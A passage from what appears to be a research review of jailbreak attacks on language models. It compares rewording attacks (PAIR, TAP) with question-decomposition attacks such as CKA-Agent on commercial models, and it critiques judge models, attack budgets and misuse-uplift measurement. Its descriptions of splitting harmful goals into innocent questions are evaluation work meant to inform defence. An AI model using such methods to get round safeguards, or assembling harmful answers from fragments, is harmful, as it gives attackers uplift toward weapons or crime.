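The levelling-off is weaker evidence than it looks. Dutt and colleagues identified harmful outputs by keywords, and a keyword test can flag harmless text, so some of the remaining "harm" may be measurement error that no filter could remove. Eliminating harmful outputs entirely is also a demanding target, because a language model normally gives almost every possible text some probability. A harmful output that appears once in a trillion answers would matter much less than one that appears once in ten.

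### When good predictions carry risk with them

Liao and colleagues asked how the risk from combined answers depends on the model's quality, and their theorem does not include filters. The composed risk is the probability that the combined answers to k permitted questions, asked in separate sessions, belong to a forbidden set, such as the set of working robot designs.

They compare this with a reference value, the risk if the answers came from an ideal source that reproduces the patterns in the training data perfectly. A real model falls short of that ideal by its excess loss, Δ, which is its average prediction error on answers from the ideal source minus the error that even the ideal source couldn't avoid. For example, if the ideal source answers a question "yes" half the time and the model says "yes" 54.5% of the time, the excess loss on that question is about 0.004 nats.

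If every question has the same average excess loss, the theorem is:

|composed risk − reference risk| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

With k = 5 and Δ = 0.004, the right-hand side is the square root of 0.01, or 0.1. If the ideal source would lead to a robot design 30% of the time, the model would do so between 20% and 40% of the time.

The proof starts by adding up the excess losses of the k answers, which total kΔ because the sessions are separate. Combining the answers can't make the model easier to tell apart from the ideal source, since it adds no new information about which of them supplied the answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then converts the total into a limit on how much the two can differ in the probability of any outcome, including a forbidden one. In the yes-or-no example, the actual difference is 0.045 and the calculated limit is 0.0447, which is slightly too low only because the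 excess loss was rounded. The limit can therefore be nearly exact.

The theorem doesn't imply that larger models, which usually predict better, are riskier, as Liao and colleagues point out. The bound limits how far a model's risk can be above or below the reference risk. Suppose the reference risk is still 30% and a small model has an excess loss of 0.1. For five questions the bound is then 0.5, so the small model's risk could be anything from 0 to 80%. A larger model with an excess loss of 0.004 must have a risk between 20% and 40%. Between the two models, risk could have risen from 10% to 35% or fallen from 50% to 35%. If the training data contain nothing from which anybody could assemble a robot design, the reference risk may be close to zero, and better prediction brings the model's risk closer to that.

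The theorem treats the training data as the ideal, but developers use safety training to move a model's answers away from that data and toward refusals. This can raise the excess loss on some permitted questions and loosen the bound, even as the actual risk falls. The assumption that larger models have lower excess loss is much more reliable before safety training than after it.

The example's numbers also make the bound look more useful than it is for longer answers, because excess loss accumulates over the whole answer. If an answer has 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the model's excess loss averages 0.01 nats per token, Δ is 1 and the bound for five questions is about 1.58. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound then gives no information. For answers of realistic length, the theorem is better read as an explanation of how risk could pass from data to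 models than as a way of calculating that risk.

Liao and colleagues tested that explanation on small models they trained themselves. They took 100 how-to instructions, broke each into separate facts and put the facts into the training text without the instructions. Wider models, which use more numbers to represent each token, gave the missing instructions higher probability, and the advantage over a matched control also grew with width. The result supports the idea that a larger model can piece together scattered facts. To examine whether this makes real products more useful to an attacker, they separately tested existing models.

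### Room for defenders

The three theories assume very different things about the defender. Glukhov and colleagues give the provider unlimited computing power but require it to know which answers are forbidden, what attackers might already believe and how many questions they can ask. If a provider could meet those conditions for a narrow subject with few honest users, it could have a guarantee and might accept the loss to those users. For general questions about batteries, it could neither meet the conditions nor accept the loss. Ball and colleagues require much less knowledge of the attacker, but their result for input filters needs a large gap in computing power and a model built to exploit that gap. A defender can respond by giving filters more computing power, inspecting the model's internals or checking the answers.

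Liao and colleagues' theorem doesn't include a defender, so it can't show that defence is futile. A developer could lower the reference risk by removing some of the ingredients from the training data, or could train the model to depart from the data on the questions that matter most. Either step could also remove answers that honest users need, and the theorem doesn't estimate that loss.

None of the three results covers a monitor that links one user's questions across sessions. Ball and colleagues study one prompt at a time, and the other two assume that the attacker can keep conversations separate. A provider that can link conversations therefore has evidence that these results leave out, though a determined attacker may spread the questions over several accounts.

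The theory also leaves out adaptive decomposition. The proofs about combined answers, by Glukhov and colleagues and by Liao and colleagues, assume that the k questions are chosen without regard to the answers. A tree search is likely to keep the questions on which the model was unusually helpful. An average over questions chosen in advance may be a poor guide to these, so estimates of how well such a search works have to come from experiments.

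## Head-to-head experiments on commercial models

Few studies have run rewording and decomposition attacks against the same models with the same goals. Rongzhe Wei and nine colleagues did so in *The Trojan Knowledge*, which came out in December 2025 and appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They compared eight attacks, including their own CKA-Agent, on four models. Newer models have since replaced those four, so the results show how guardrails performed in late 2025.

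### 288 goals, four targets and one judge

The 288 test goals came from two public collections of harmful requests, 126 from HarmBench and 162 from StrongREJECT. They covered weapons and drugs, cybercrime, violence and other crimes. Wei and colleagues chose categories that require specialist knowledge and several steps of reasoning, because developers usually guard these most strictly. The selection probably favours decomposition, because such goals are also the easiest to divide. A robot design, for example, can be split into questions about batteries and motors, unlike a single forbidden fact.

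The targets were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B, which anyone can download. Every attack that needed an attacker model used the same one, a version of the open model Qwen3-32B that no longer refuses requests. This prevented a method from coming out ahead just because it used a more capable attacker model.

The judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each result on four levels. Suppose again that the forbidden goal is a robot. A refusal gets the lowest grade. If the model goes along with the request but writes only that a robot needs a body and some power, the answer is "vacuous". An answer that specifies the motor but leaves out the wiring is a partial success, and a design detailed enough to build from is a full success. The rates below count only full successes, a stricter standard than in studies that count any answer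 other than a refusal as a success.

For PAIR and TAP, the judge graded the target model's own output, but for decomposition it graded an answer that the attacker model had assembled from the target's replies. The attacker model could fully answer most of the HarmBench goals by itself.

### Rewording against weak and strong refusals

The table gives full-success rates on HarmBench as percentages. The static decomposition attack is an earlier system called Multi-Agent Jailbreak, and the adaptive one is CKA-Agent.

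| Attack | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 15.1 | 22.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 81.0 | 90.5 | – | 3.2 |
| TAP | 82.4 | 84.9 | 9.5 | 10.4 |
| Static decomposition | 79.4 | 81.8 | 76.2 | 78.6 |
| Adaptive decomposition | 96.8 | 96.8 | 97.6 | 96.0 |

One cell is empty because the four grades published for PAIR on GPT-oss-120B add up to 139%. The grades for PAIR on Gemini 2.5 Pro add up to 104%, but PAIR scored 92.1% on that model under a second judge model, whose grades add up to 100%.

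On Claude Haiku 4.5, PAIR, which rewords the goal, succeeded for four of the 126 goals, while static decomposition, which splits the goal according to a fixed plan, succeeded for 99. The two methods effectively tied on Gemini 2.5 Flash, where PAIR led by two goals, but PAIR led by almost nine percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Results on the StrongREJECT goals were similar. TAP beat static decomposition by 87.0% to 79.0% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost by 12.4% to 81.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

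Rewording's success rate therefore dropped sharply only on models with strong refusals, while static decomposition succeeded between 76% and 82% of the time on all four models. This fits the paper's argument that reworded prompts keep traces of the forbidden goal, which a well-trained model can recognise.

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full answers to 22% of the HarmBench goals when asked directly. Its refusals may have been weak, or some of the goals may not have been clearly forbidden. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the second problem in a different set of test prompts. They judged that only one of ten prompts that supposedly broke OpenAI's rules on political activity clearly did so. This uncertainty matters less for StrongREJECT, where direct requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only 1.9% of the time and the attacks still compared in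 much the same way.

Both collections have been public since 2024, so developers may also have trained their models to refuse these particular requests. That would hurt PAIR and TAP, whose prompts ask for the listed goal in other words, more than it would hurt decomposition. The gap on Claude Haiku 4.5 might therefore be smaller on new goals, though such training seems unlikely to explain most of it.

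The "strong guardrails" in this experiment were mainly trained refusals. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models. Anthropic had put its constitutional classifiers on three of them, but not on Claude Haiku 4.5. Wei and colleagues tried some add-on filters in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the rates in the table are weak evidence of how a product with every layer of defence switched on would perform.

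### Showing the target the whole conversation

In the main experiment, the target model received each of CKA-Agent's questions without the earlier ones, so it could hardly connect the battery question with the one about torque. Wei and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which each question came with all the earlier questions and answers from the same line of questioning.

With the history, full success on HarmBench fell from 96.0% to 88.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 (nine fewer goals) and from 97.6% to 78.6% on GPT-oss-120B (24 fewer). It fell to 92.1% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly changed on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper describes GPT-oss-120B as only marginally more resistant in this version, which understates a 19-point drop. Most of the 24 goals that no longer fully succeeded on that model still partly succeeded.

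*The Trojan Knowledge* concludes that current models can't infer a harmful goal from a series of innocent questions. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the four tested models usually kept answering when the conversation contained evidence of the goal. A model might infer that a user is building a robot and still not treat that as a reason to withhold a fact about batteries. Testing whether the models missed the goal or noticed it and answered anyway would require asking them what they think the user is trying to do, but the paper reports only the outcomes of the attacks.

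The target also had access to only one branch of the search. If CKA-Agent had explored a robot on wheels and then a robot on legs, the model answering questions about legs would not have had access to the questions about wheels. Even so, the result suggests that a longer memory alone would not be enough. The target had access to a whole line of questioning, but with ordinary refusal training it made little use of that context. A separate monitor that only judges the conversation might do better.

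### What the judge could not check

The judge model rated how specific and complete an answer looked, and nobody built the robot to test the design. A design with a motor too weak to move its own battery could still have counted as a full success if it was detailed and confidently written. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which judge models gave more weight to completeness and formatting than to factual accuracy.

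Researchers can avoid this problem by using questions with known answers. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse questions on harmless subjects such as mathematics, jailbroke them, and marked the answers. All the jailbreaks they tried got past the refusals in mathematics, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%. The loss seems to be smaller in more capable models. Across 28 jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its performance on average and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a tenth. Those attacks alter or disguise the prompt, whereas an attacker using decomposition asks plain questions, which a model should answer about as well as usual. Mistakes are more likely when the attacker combines the answers, and neither study tested that step.

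Wei and colleagues checked their judge by having ten doctoral researchers in electrical engineering and computer science grade 40 results. Five of them saw only the request and the answer, and their grades had a correlation of 0.52 with the judge's, where 1 would mean the same ranking and 0 no relation. The other five also read the judge's reasoning, and the correlation rose to 0.90. Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge is reliable once graders have the background they need, but people who have just read an argument for a grade, on a subject they don't know, are likely to agree with it. The 0.52 is the only independent check, and it came from graders without training in chemistry or biology, who Wei and colleagues say were too lenient.

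Changing the judge model also changed the results. With the stricter Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, CKA-Agent's success rate fell from 96.0% to 88.1% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 97.6% to 86.5% on GPT-oss-120B. Both drops are larger than the variation of about 5% that the paper reports. The ranking also changed slightly when GPT-5 mini was the judge, with TAP beating CKA-Agent by 96.9% to 95.0% on the StrongREJECT goals against Gemini 2.5 Flash.

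The choice of judge matters most for the comparison between the two kinds of decomposition. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the adaptive attack led the static one by 17 points with the original judge, by 13 or 14 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and by fewer than six with GPT-5 mini. The gap between decomposition and rewording on that model depends much less on the judge. On StrongREJECT, the rewording attacks PAIR and TAP scored at most 15% with any of the three judges, while both decomposition attacks scored at least 77%.

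Using one judge throughout doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues show why with a short formula:

measured rate = a × true rate + b × (1 − true rate)

Here a is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and b is the share of failures that it wrongly accepts. Suppose that two attacks each truly succeed half the time and that the judge classifies 80% of each attack's results correctly. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.3 for the first attack, its measured success rate is 60%. If a is 0.76 and b is 0.16 for the second, its measured rate is 46%. A judge could easily make different mistakes on a tidy summary written by an attacker model than on a reply taken directly from the target.

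CKA-Agent and PAIR had a further advantage over static decomposition because Gemini 2.5 Flash both checked whether they had succeeded as they ran and gave the final grade. An attack that continues until the judge accepts an answer will sometimes stop at one accepted by mistake. If a judge wrongly accepts one failed answer in ten, an attack that submits five independent failed answers has a 41% chance of getting at least one accepted. When Gemini 2.5 Pro regraded the HarmBench results, CKA-Agent lost more points than static decomposition on three of the four targets, as one would expect if some of its successes were grading errors.

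Weaker ways of judging success can distort results far more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% when a language model graded the content. On one model, most of the selected replies had only translated the request back into English. The four-level scale in *The Trojan Knowledge* would probably have caught these.

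### How many attempts did each attack get?

Wei and colleagues kept query counts for all the attacks within the same order of magnitude, so one attack could have sent the target several times as many queries as another. Differences of that size can change which attack does better. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, a rewriting attack led a storytelling attack by 32 points when it could collect up to 25 answers per goal and the storytelling attack only one. When both were limited to five answers per goal and the rewriting attack used a simpler search, it trailed by 50 points.

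Chouldechova and colleagues found that repeating an unaltered request can appear nearly as effective as a sophisticated attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, and drew 50 answers to each. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study had scored 88% on the same model, with a different judge.

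Unequal budgets can't explain why rewording failed on Claude Haiku 4.5. PAIR succeeded there for 3.2% of the goals, and even with ten times as many chances, each independent, its rate would have risen to only about 28%. But extra attempts may explain some of the 17-point lead of adaptive over static decomposition. The static attack succeeds 78.6% of the time, so two independent runs would produce at least one success 95.4% of the time, almost exactly CKA-Agent's rate. Real runs aren't independent, because a static attack that fails on a goal once will often fail on it again. Still, a fair test would have given the static attack a second plan whenever its first one failed.

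The older attacks may also have done worse than they could have, since researchers naturally spend more time tuning their own method than somebody else's. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), a position paper, objects to the common practice of comparing a new attack with older ones using only one configuration of each, because success rates vary widely with the settings.

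### Later tests, including newer models

Zhang and colleagues tested three multi-turn attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5, using 159 goals. X-Teaming, which had failed on every goal in *The Trojan Knowledge*, succeeded on one. Crescendo, which gradually leads a conversation towards the forbidden request, succeeded on 34 (21%), and a hybrid of the two succeeded on 29. Wei and colleagues had not tested Crescendo, and the other multi-turn attack they tested, ActorBreaker, succeeded about 8% of the time on HarmBench. Attacks that eventually reveal their goal therefore worked somewhat better against this model than the original comparison suggests, but still far less often than decomposition.

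*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) provides the best later evidence on rewording. Franco ran TAP with 7,826 harmful requests against three newer Anthropic models, and it succeeded for 8.5% of them on Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% on Fable 5 and 8.8% on Fable 5.1. PAIR, tried on only part of the collection, reached 7.7% on Opus 4.8 and 4.7% on Fable 5. These rates are close to those on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model generation earlier. They don't show steady progress from one release to the next, although the Fable 5.1 tests used a different attacker model, which makes that comparison uncertain. The study did not include the output filters and monitoring that a finished product may add.

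Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed. The single model that guided PAIR against Opus 4.8 flagged about half of all attempts as successes, and the panel confirmed fewer than one in six of those. The five judges also differed widely from one another. Across all flagged attempts, the strictest accepted 20% and the most lenient 67%.

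Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested decomposition on newer models and relied much less on judges. They gave 253 harmful computer tasks to seven AI agents (language models that can operate software) in a simulated workplace. Each agent received every task once as a whole and once as a series of steps, with its memory cleared between steps. About three quarters of the checks for success were fixed rules applied to the system afterwards, such as whether a certain file had been uploaded. An attempt succeeded only if it passed every check.

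Six of the agents, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, completed at most 2.8% of tasks given whole and 43% to 68% of tasks divided into steps. They refused about nine in ten of the whole tasks, and refused at least one step in 6% to 17% of the divided ones. Most of the remaining failures were ordinary mistakes using the software. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking rather than caution.

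This is stronger evidence than a judge's opinion of a text, because the harmful change took place in the simulated system. It also suggests that newer models were still vulnerable to static decomposition in 2026. But Kothamasu and colleagues designed the tasks to be split up, and their way of splitting them also hid some of the harmful details, so the rates don't apply to harmful goals in general. They didn't test rewording attacks for comparison. Neither they nor Franco tested adaptive decomposition, so their results include no figure for newer models comparable to CKA-Agent's 96%.

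## Does the attacker gain anything? Experiments on misuse uplift

CKA-Agent's success rate of about 96% does not measure how much of each final answer came from the target model. An attacker who can already design a robot gains nothing from a jailbreak that produces the same design, but the jailbreak still counts as a success.

To measure the gain, researchers subtract what the attacker could do without the target. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define misuse uplift on a set of tasks as follows:

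uplift = r_attack − r_weak

Here r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes accurately with the target's help, and r_weak is the share that the attacker's own unguarded model completes when asked directly. (The paper first appeared as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.)

An attack with a high success rate can have negative uplift. Suppose a target model without guardrails would answer 90% of a set of robot questions correctly. A jailbreak gets it to answer 95% of them, but damages its reasoning so much that only 45% of those answers are right, so the attacker gets correct answers to 43% of the questions. If the attacker's own model could have answered 60% correctly, using the jailbreak has lost them 17 percentage points.

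Nikolić and colleagues call the loss of accuracy in jailbroken models' answers the "jailbreak tax" and found some of the largest losses with PAIR and TAP. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, accuracy fell nearly twice as much on the task that needed the most reasoning as on the one that relied mainly on recall. Decomposition probably avoids most of this loss because it uses plain questions, so the attacker's prior knowledge matters more.

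### What CKA-Agent's attacker model could do alone

*The Trojan Knowledge* tests this on the 126 HarmBench goals. Wei and colleagues asked the attacker model to fulfil each goal by itself and compared the results with CKA-Agent's. The table gives the number of goals in each group, counting only full successes.

| Who fulfilled the goal | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-oss-120B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
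|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 96 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Only CKA-Agent | 26 | 26 | 27 | 26 |
| Only the attacker model alone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the target, CKA-Agent fulfilled 122 goals. The attacker model alone fulfilled 98, including 96 of the same goals, so almost four in five of CKA-Agent's successes didn't require the target. The net gain from using the target was 24 goals, or 19 percentage points. On the other three targets, it was between 23 and 25 goals.

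Wei and colleagues conclude that the target model is an "indispensable" source of knowledge. That may be true of the 26 goals that only CKA-Agent fulfilled, and chance can't explain them. If the target added nothing, either side would be equally likely to fulfill each of the 28 goals that only one of them fulfilled, and a split as uneven as 26 to 2 would occur about three times in a million.

But besides drawing on the target's knowledge, CKA-Agent divided each goal into parts and could try again when a judge rejected its answer. If the attacker model had only one attempt when it worked alone, the extra attempts may account for some of the 26 goals. A fairer comparison would run the whole search with the attacker model answering its own questions. Grading also matters, because the stricter judge removed ten of CKA-Agent's successes on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the net gain was only 23.

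Static decomposition also adds little or nothing to the 98 goals that the attacker model fulfilled by itself. In the main experiment, the attack fulfilled 96 goals on GPT-oss-120B, 99 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and 100 and 103 on the two Gemini models. So although it succeeded nearly 80% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, the net gain there was one goal. The attack may have fulfilled some goals that the attacker model couldn't and failed on others that it could. If so, an attacker who kept the better answer each time would gain somewhat more.

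The gains are small partly because HarmBench's goals are easy. The attacker model fulfilled 98 goals on its own, so no attack could have added more than 28, and CKA-Agent added 26. Brown and colleagues found that most of the models they tried, including fairly weak ones, scored above 80% on HarmBench's chemical, biological and cybercrime goals after a simple jailbreak. Results on goals this easy can't show whether a strong target would help with difficult ones.

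### Combining a guarded model with an unguarded one

The claim that attackers can misuse safe models by combining them comes from *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024). Developers usually test one model at a time. A strong model passes because it refuses harmful requests, and a weak one because it can't carry them out. Jones and colleagues point out that many forbidden tasks consist of a difficult harmless part and an easy harmful part. If robots were forbidden but remote-controlled cars were not, an attacker could have the strong model design a car, which its rules allow, and have the weak model make the small change that turns the car into a robot.

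Jones and colleagues tested this on 300 forbidden programming tasks, with GPT-4 grading the results. Llama 2 70B, a weak open model, succeeded on 2.0% of the tasks by itself. Claude 3 Opus, which nearly always refused, succeeded on none. Together they succeeded on 42.7%. The researchers also ran a control missing from the comparison with CKA-Agent, in which one model did both parts of the work. Llama 2 70B then reached only 3.3%, so most of the gain came from the stronger model rather than from splitting the task.

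The gain depended heavily on the weak model, which had to be capable enough to use the help but still need it. Mixtral 8x7B already succeeded on 25.3% of the tasks alone and rose to just 31.3% with Claude 3 Opus. Llama 2 13B rose only from zero to 4.0%, apparently because it couldn't manage even the easy part.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that one model wrote the tasks and another graded them, but they argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. Brown and colleagues object to another part of the study, on hacking scripts, because newer guarded models didn't refuse its example tasks, so an attacker could have asked those models directly.

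### Fifty questions chosen to be difficult

Brown and colleagues designed a test to make uplift visible. They call it Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD) because they also used it to test monitors that keep track of earlier queries. Each question must be one that weak models get wrong, guarded models refuse, and strong models that don't refuse can answer correctly.

They had GPT-4.1 write about 4,800 multiple-choice questions and then filtered them. They kept the 4,042 on which three strong, willing models all chose the same answer, and then the 1,227 of those that two guarded Claude models refused. Finally, they removed every question that two weak models could answer with any regularity, which left 50 questions in biology. (An appendix describes three rounds of writing with 7,500 candidates in total, but the final number is the same.)

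The attacker used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to divide each question into parts and combine the target's answers. The table shows the percentage of the 50 questions that each method answered correctly. Every attack had the same limit on calls to the target.

| Target model | Asking directly | PAIR | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 45.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
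| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 62.7 | 52.8 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 64.7 | 68.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.0 | 79.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 84.7 | 82.0 |

Decomposition had its largest lead over PAIR on GPT-5, which refused almost all direct requests. PAIR did better on Gemini 2.5 Pro. This matches the results in *The Trojan Knowledge*, where rewording failed against strong refusals and did well against weak ones. The agreement is useful because BSD uses an answer key instead of a judge model's ratings.

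On Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, an attacker could get most of the answers just by asking. Splitting a question also makes the answers worse, because a weak model has to put the pieces back together. When Brown and colleagues tried decomposition on questions the target was willing to answer, it did worse than asking directly.

The models' trained refusals still reduced the attacker's gain from decomposition, though they didn't eliminate it. GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the harmless-looking parts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42.0%, and the attack did better against models that answered more of them. In Liao and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 answered far more, 79% of questions, without any refusal, possibly because that study covered twelve fields, while all the BSD questions here come from biology, which developers guard closely.

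### Guessing, sample size and format

The rise from 1.3% to 45.3% on GPT-5 overstates the gain. The questions are multiple choice with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. When asked directly, GPT-5 scored below that only because refusals count as wrong answers. Brown and colleagues also had Qwen2.5-7B do every step itself, including answering its own questions, and it scored between 28% and 33%. Compared with this baseline, access to GPT-5 added 12 to 18 percentage points, and access to Gemini 2.5 Pro added 46 to 52.

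Guessing also distorts the comparison between PAIR and decomposition. In a decomposition attack, the weak model picks an option even when the target refuses, so it sometimes gets the answer right by luck. A PAIR attempt that ends in a refusal scores nothing. Suppose PAIR reached its 13.3% by getting GPT-5 to answer 15% of the questions, most of them correctly. An attacker who guessed on the other 85% would get about another 21% of all the questions right, for a total of nearly 35%. Decomposition's lead would shrink from 32 points to about 11, or five or six questions out of 50.

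Most scores in the table have margins of two or three points, which measure how much the results varied across repeated runs on the same 50 questions. A different 50 questions could change the scores much more. If the model answered each question either correctly every time or incorrectly every time, the 95% margin for a score of 45% on 50 questions would be about 14 points. The nine-point difference between PAIR and decomposition on Gemini 2.5 Pro is about four questions, too few to rank the two attacks with confidence.

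The multiple-choice format probably makes decomposition easier. If a question asks which of four motors would suit a robot, the attacker can ask about each motor in turn. Someone designing a robot from scratch has no such list. A working design also takes much more than the right motor, so a correct answer on BSD is at most one part of what an attacker would need for real misuse.

Brown and colleagues relied on their three strong models instead of an expert for the answer key, treating an answer as correct when all three agreed on it. One of the three, GPT-4.1, had also written the questions. If all three shared a mistake, a target that made the same mistake would get credit for it. However, the scores rise with models' general ability in biology, as one would expect if most of the key is right.

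Even with these problems, BSD is evidence against Wei and colleagues' argument about static decomposition in *The Trojan Knowledge*. They argue that an attacker who knows enough to divide a specialised goal properly doesn't need a jailbreak, and that one who doesn't know enough can't divide it. But people often know what to ask without knowing the answer. They may know that a robot needs a motor but not how powerful it should be. On BSD, a model that did little better than guessing still wrote questions whose answers raised its score, although the printed answer options may have helped it decide what to ask.

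### A better-equipped attacker gains less

Qwen2.5-7B was far from the best unguarded model available in 2025. Brown and colleagues repeated the experiment with four much larger open models. With GPT-5 as the target, the gain depended heavily on which open model the attacker started with. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B answered 73% both alone and with help.

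Llama 3.1-405B gained 37 points, the most of the three, but it started at only 34%, partly because it refused some of the questions. An attacker could remove those refusals or switch to a model without them. The 37-point gain therefore overstates how much GPT-5 helps an attacker who can choose among open models.

BSD has only 15 cybersecurity questions, and the uplift on them was generally smaller than in biology. Models refused fewer of these questions to begin with, so decomposition had less to add.

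Uplift is a gap between two models, so it changes whenever either of them does. A new open model can reduce the uplift from every guarded model without any improvement in their guardrails. This doesn't make the world safer, because the attacker can now do the work without a guarded model. A stronger guarded model can increase the uplift again. Brown and colleagues also note that a guarded model could help an attacker who already has an equally good model, for instance by running much faster or having better tools. Accuracy on fifty questions wouldn't capture this.

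The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available. Researchers therefore can't simply apply the 2025 uplift figures for attacks on commercial models to the products of late 2026. They would have to measure both the new targets and the new baseline.

### Larger targets and partial refusals

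Liao and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether larger models carry more risk, so they tested this in their study of 600 harmful goals. They varied only the target model. The same unguarded 14-billion-parameter model wrote all the questions and combined each target's answers into a text. The four judge models then read the goal and two of these texts, without knowing which targets had supplied the answers, and chose the text that offered more practical help.

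Larger models tended to win within each family, which included three Qwen3 models (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) and three Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion). The attacker model and the questions stayed the same, so the larger targets must have supplied fragments that the judges found more useful. The judges often disagreed on some of the pairs, and no experts checked their choices.

A model can win such a comparison without providing uplift. One text may describe a slightly better robot than another, but both may be worse than what the attacker model could have written alone, and the main comparison didn't include a text the attacker model wrote alone. The smallest Qwen3 model is less than a twentieth of the attacker model's size, so it probably gave it little useful information. The larger models may therefore have won some comparisons only because the small model's answers were wrong or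 unhelpful.

GPT-5.2 was competitive in these comparisons even though it refused 1.8% of its 3,000 questions outright and 19.2% partially. DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1% outright and 5.0% partially, and the texts built from its answers did comparatively poorly. Liao and colleagues suggest that a partial refusal can still contain fragments useful to the attacker, while an outright refusal provides almost nothing.

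This is plausible given how refusals spread over a goal's five questions. If GPT-5.2's refusals were independent, about 69% of the goals would have at least one partial or outright refusal, but 91% would have no outright refusal. In most cases, the attacker would get five answers, some of them incomplete. In practice, refusals probably cluster on the more suspicious goals, which would leave even more goals with no refusals.

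The target model also has to decide what to withhold without knowing what the attacker is missing. For example, a cautious model asked about motor torque might explain the calculation but decline to recommend a particular motor. That refusal doesn't help if the attacker only needed the calculation, or if another answer covers the choice of motor. A partial refusal works when the withheld detail is essential and the other answers don't supply it, and a model that reads one question at a time can meet both conditions only by luck.

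The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best. GPT-5.2 may have done well because its complete answers were excellent, and DeepSeek's chat model may have done poorly for reasons unrelated to refusals. Researchers could separate these effects by combining GPT-5.2's answers twice, once including the partial refusals and once leaving them out, and comparing the results.

### People in place of attacker models

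All these experiments use a weak model as the attacker. Brown and colleagues call such models cheap but imperfect substitutes for people without expertise. Trials with human participants give some idea of how imperfect they are, although these trials tested access to language models in general, not decomposition.

Access to models can greatly improve novices' performance on computer-based biology problems. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices who could use several leading models of mid-2025 were 4.16 times as accurate across a range of such problems as novices who had only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the participants were not getting everything the models could offer. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted despite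 the safeguards, so a jailbreak would add little for them.

In laboratory work, by contrast, language models didn't clearly help novices complete the tasks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without models for eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, so blocked answers are unlikely to explain the result. With so few completions, the trial can't rule out a moderate benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the model group's completion rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it. The people with models also tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

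A natural explanation is that laboratory work requires practical skill that text can't convey. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Models from 2026 did better on the same kind of question, so the 2025 result offers little reassurance about current models.

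Fewer experiments make the comparison needed to measure misuse uplift. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared help from the company's new model, Beam, with help from Kimi K3, an existing model that anyone can download. The trial was small, one participant's result differed greatly from the rest, and nobody tested the written plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded only that neither model gave novices material help. A human trial of decomposition would need a similar design, with one group using an unguarded model alone and another using the same model together with a guarded one.

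## Benchmark tests of filters that read one prompt

An input filter can stop an attack by blocking the attacker's questions before they reach the model. Researchers have tested these filters on harmful requests that were reworded and on ones that were split into smaller questions. Most of these tests used filters that anyone can download, so they are weaker evidence about the filtering products that companies sell than they seem.

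### Training a filter and choosing its threshold

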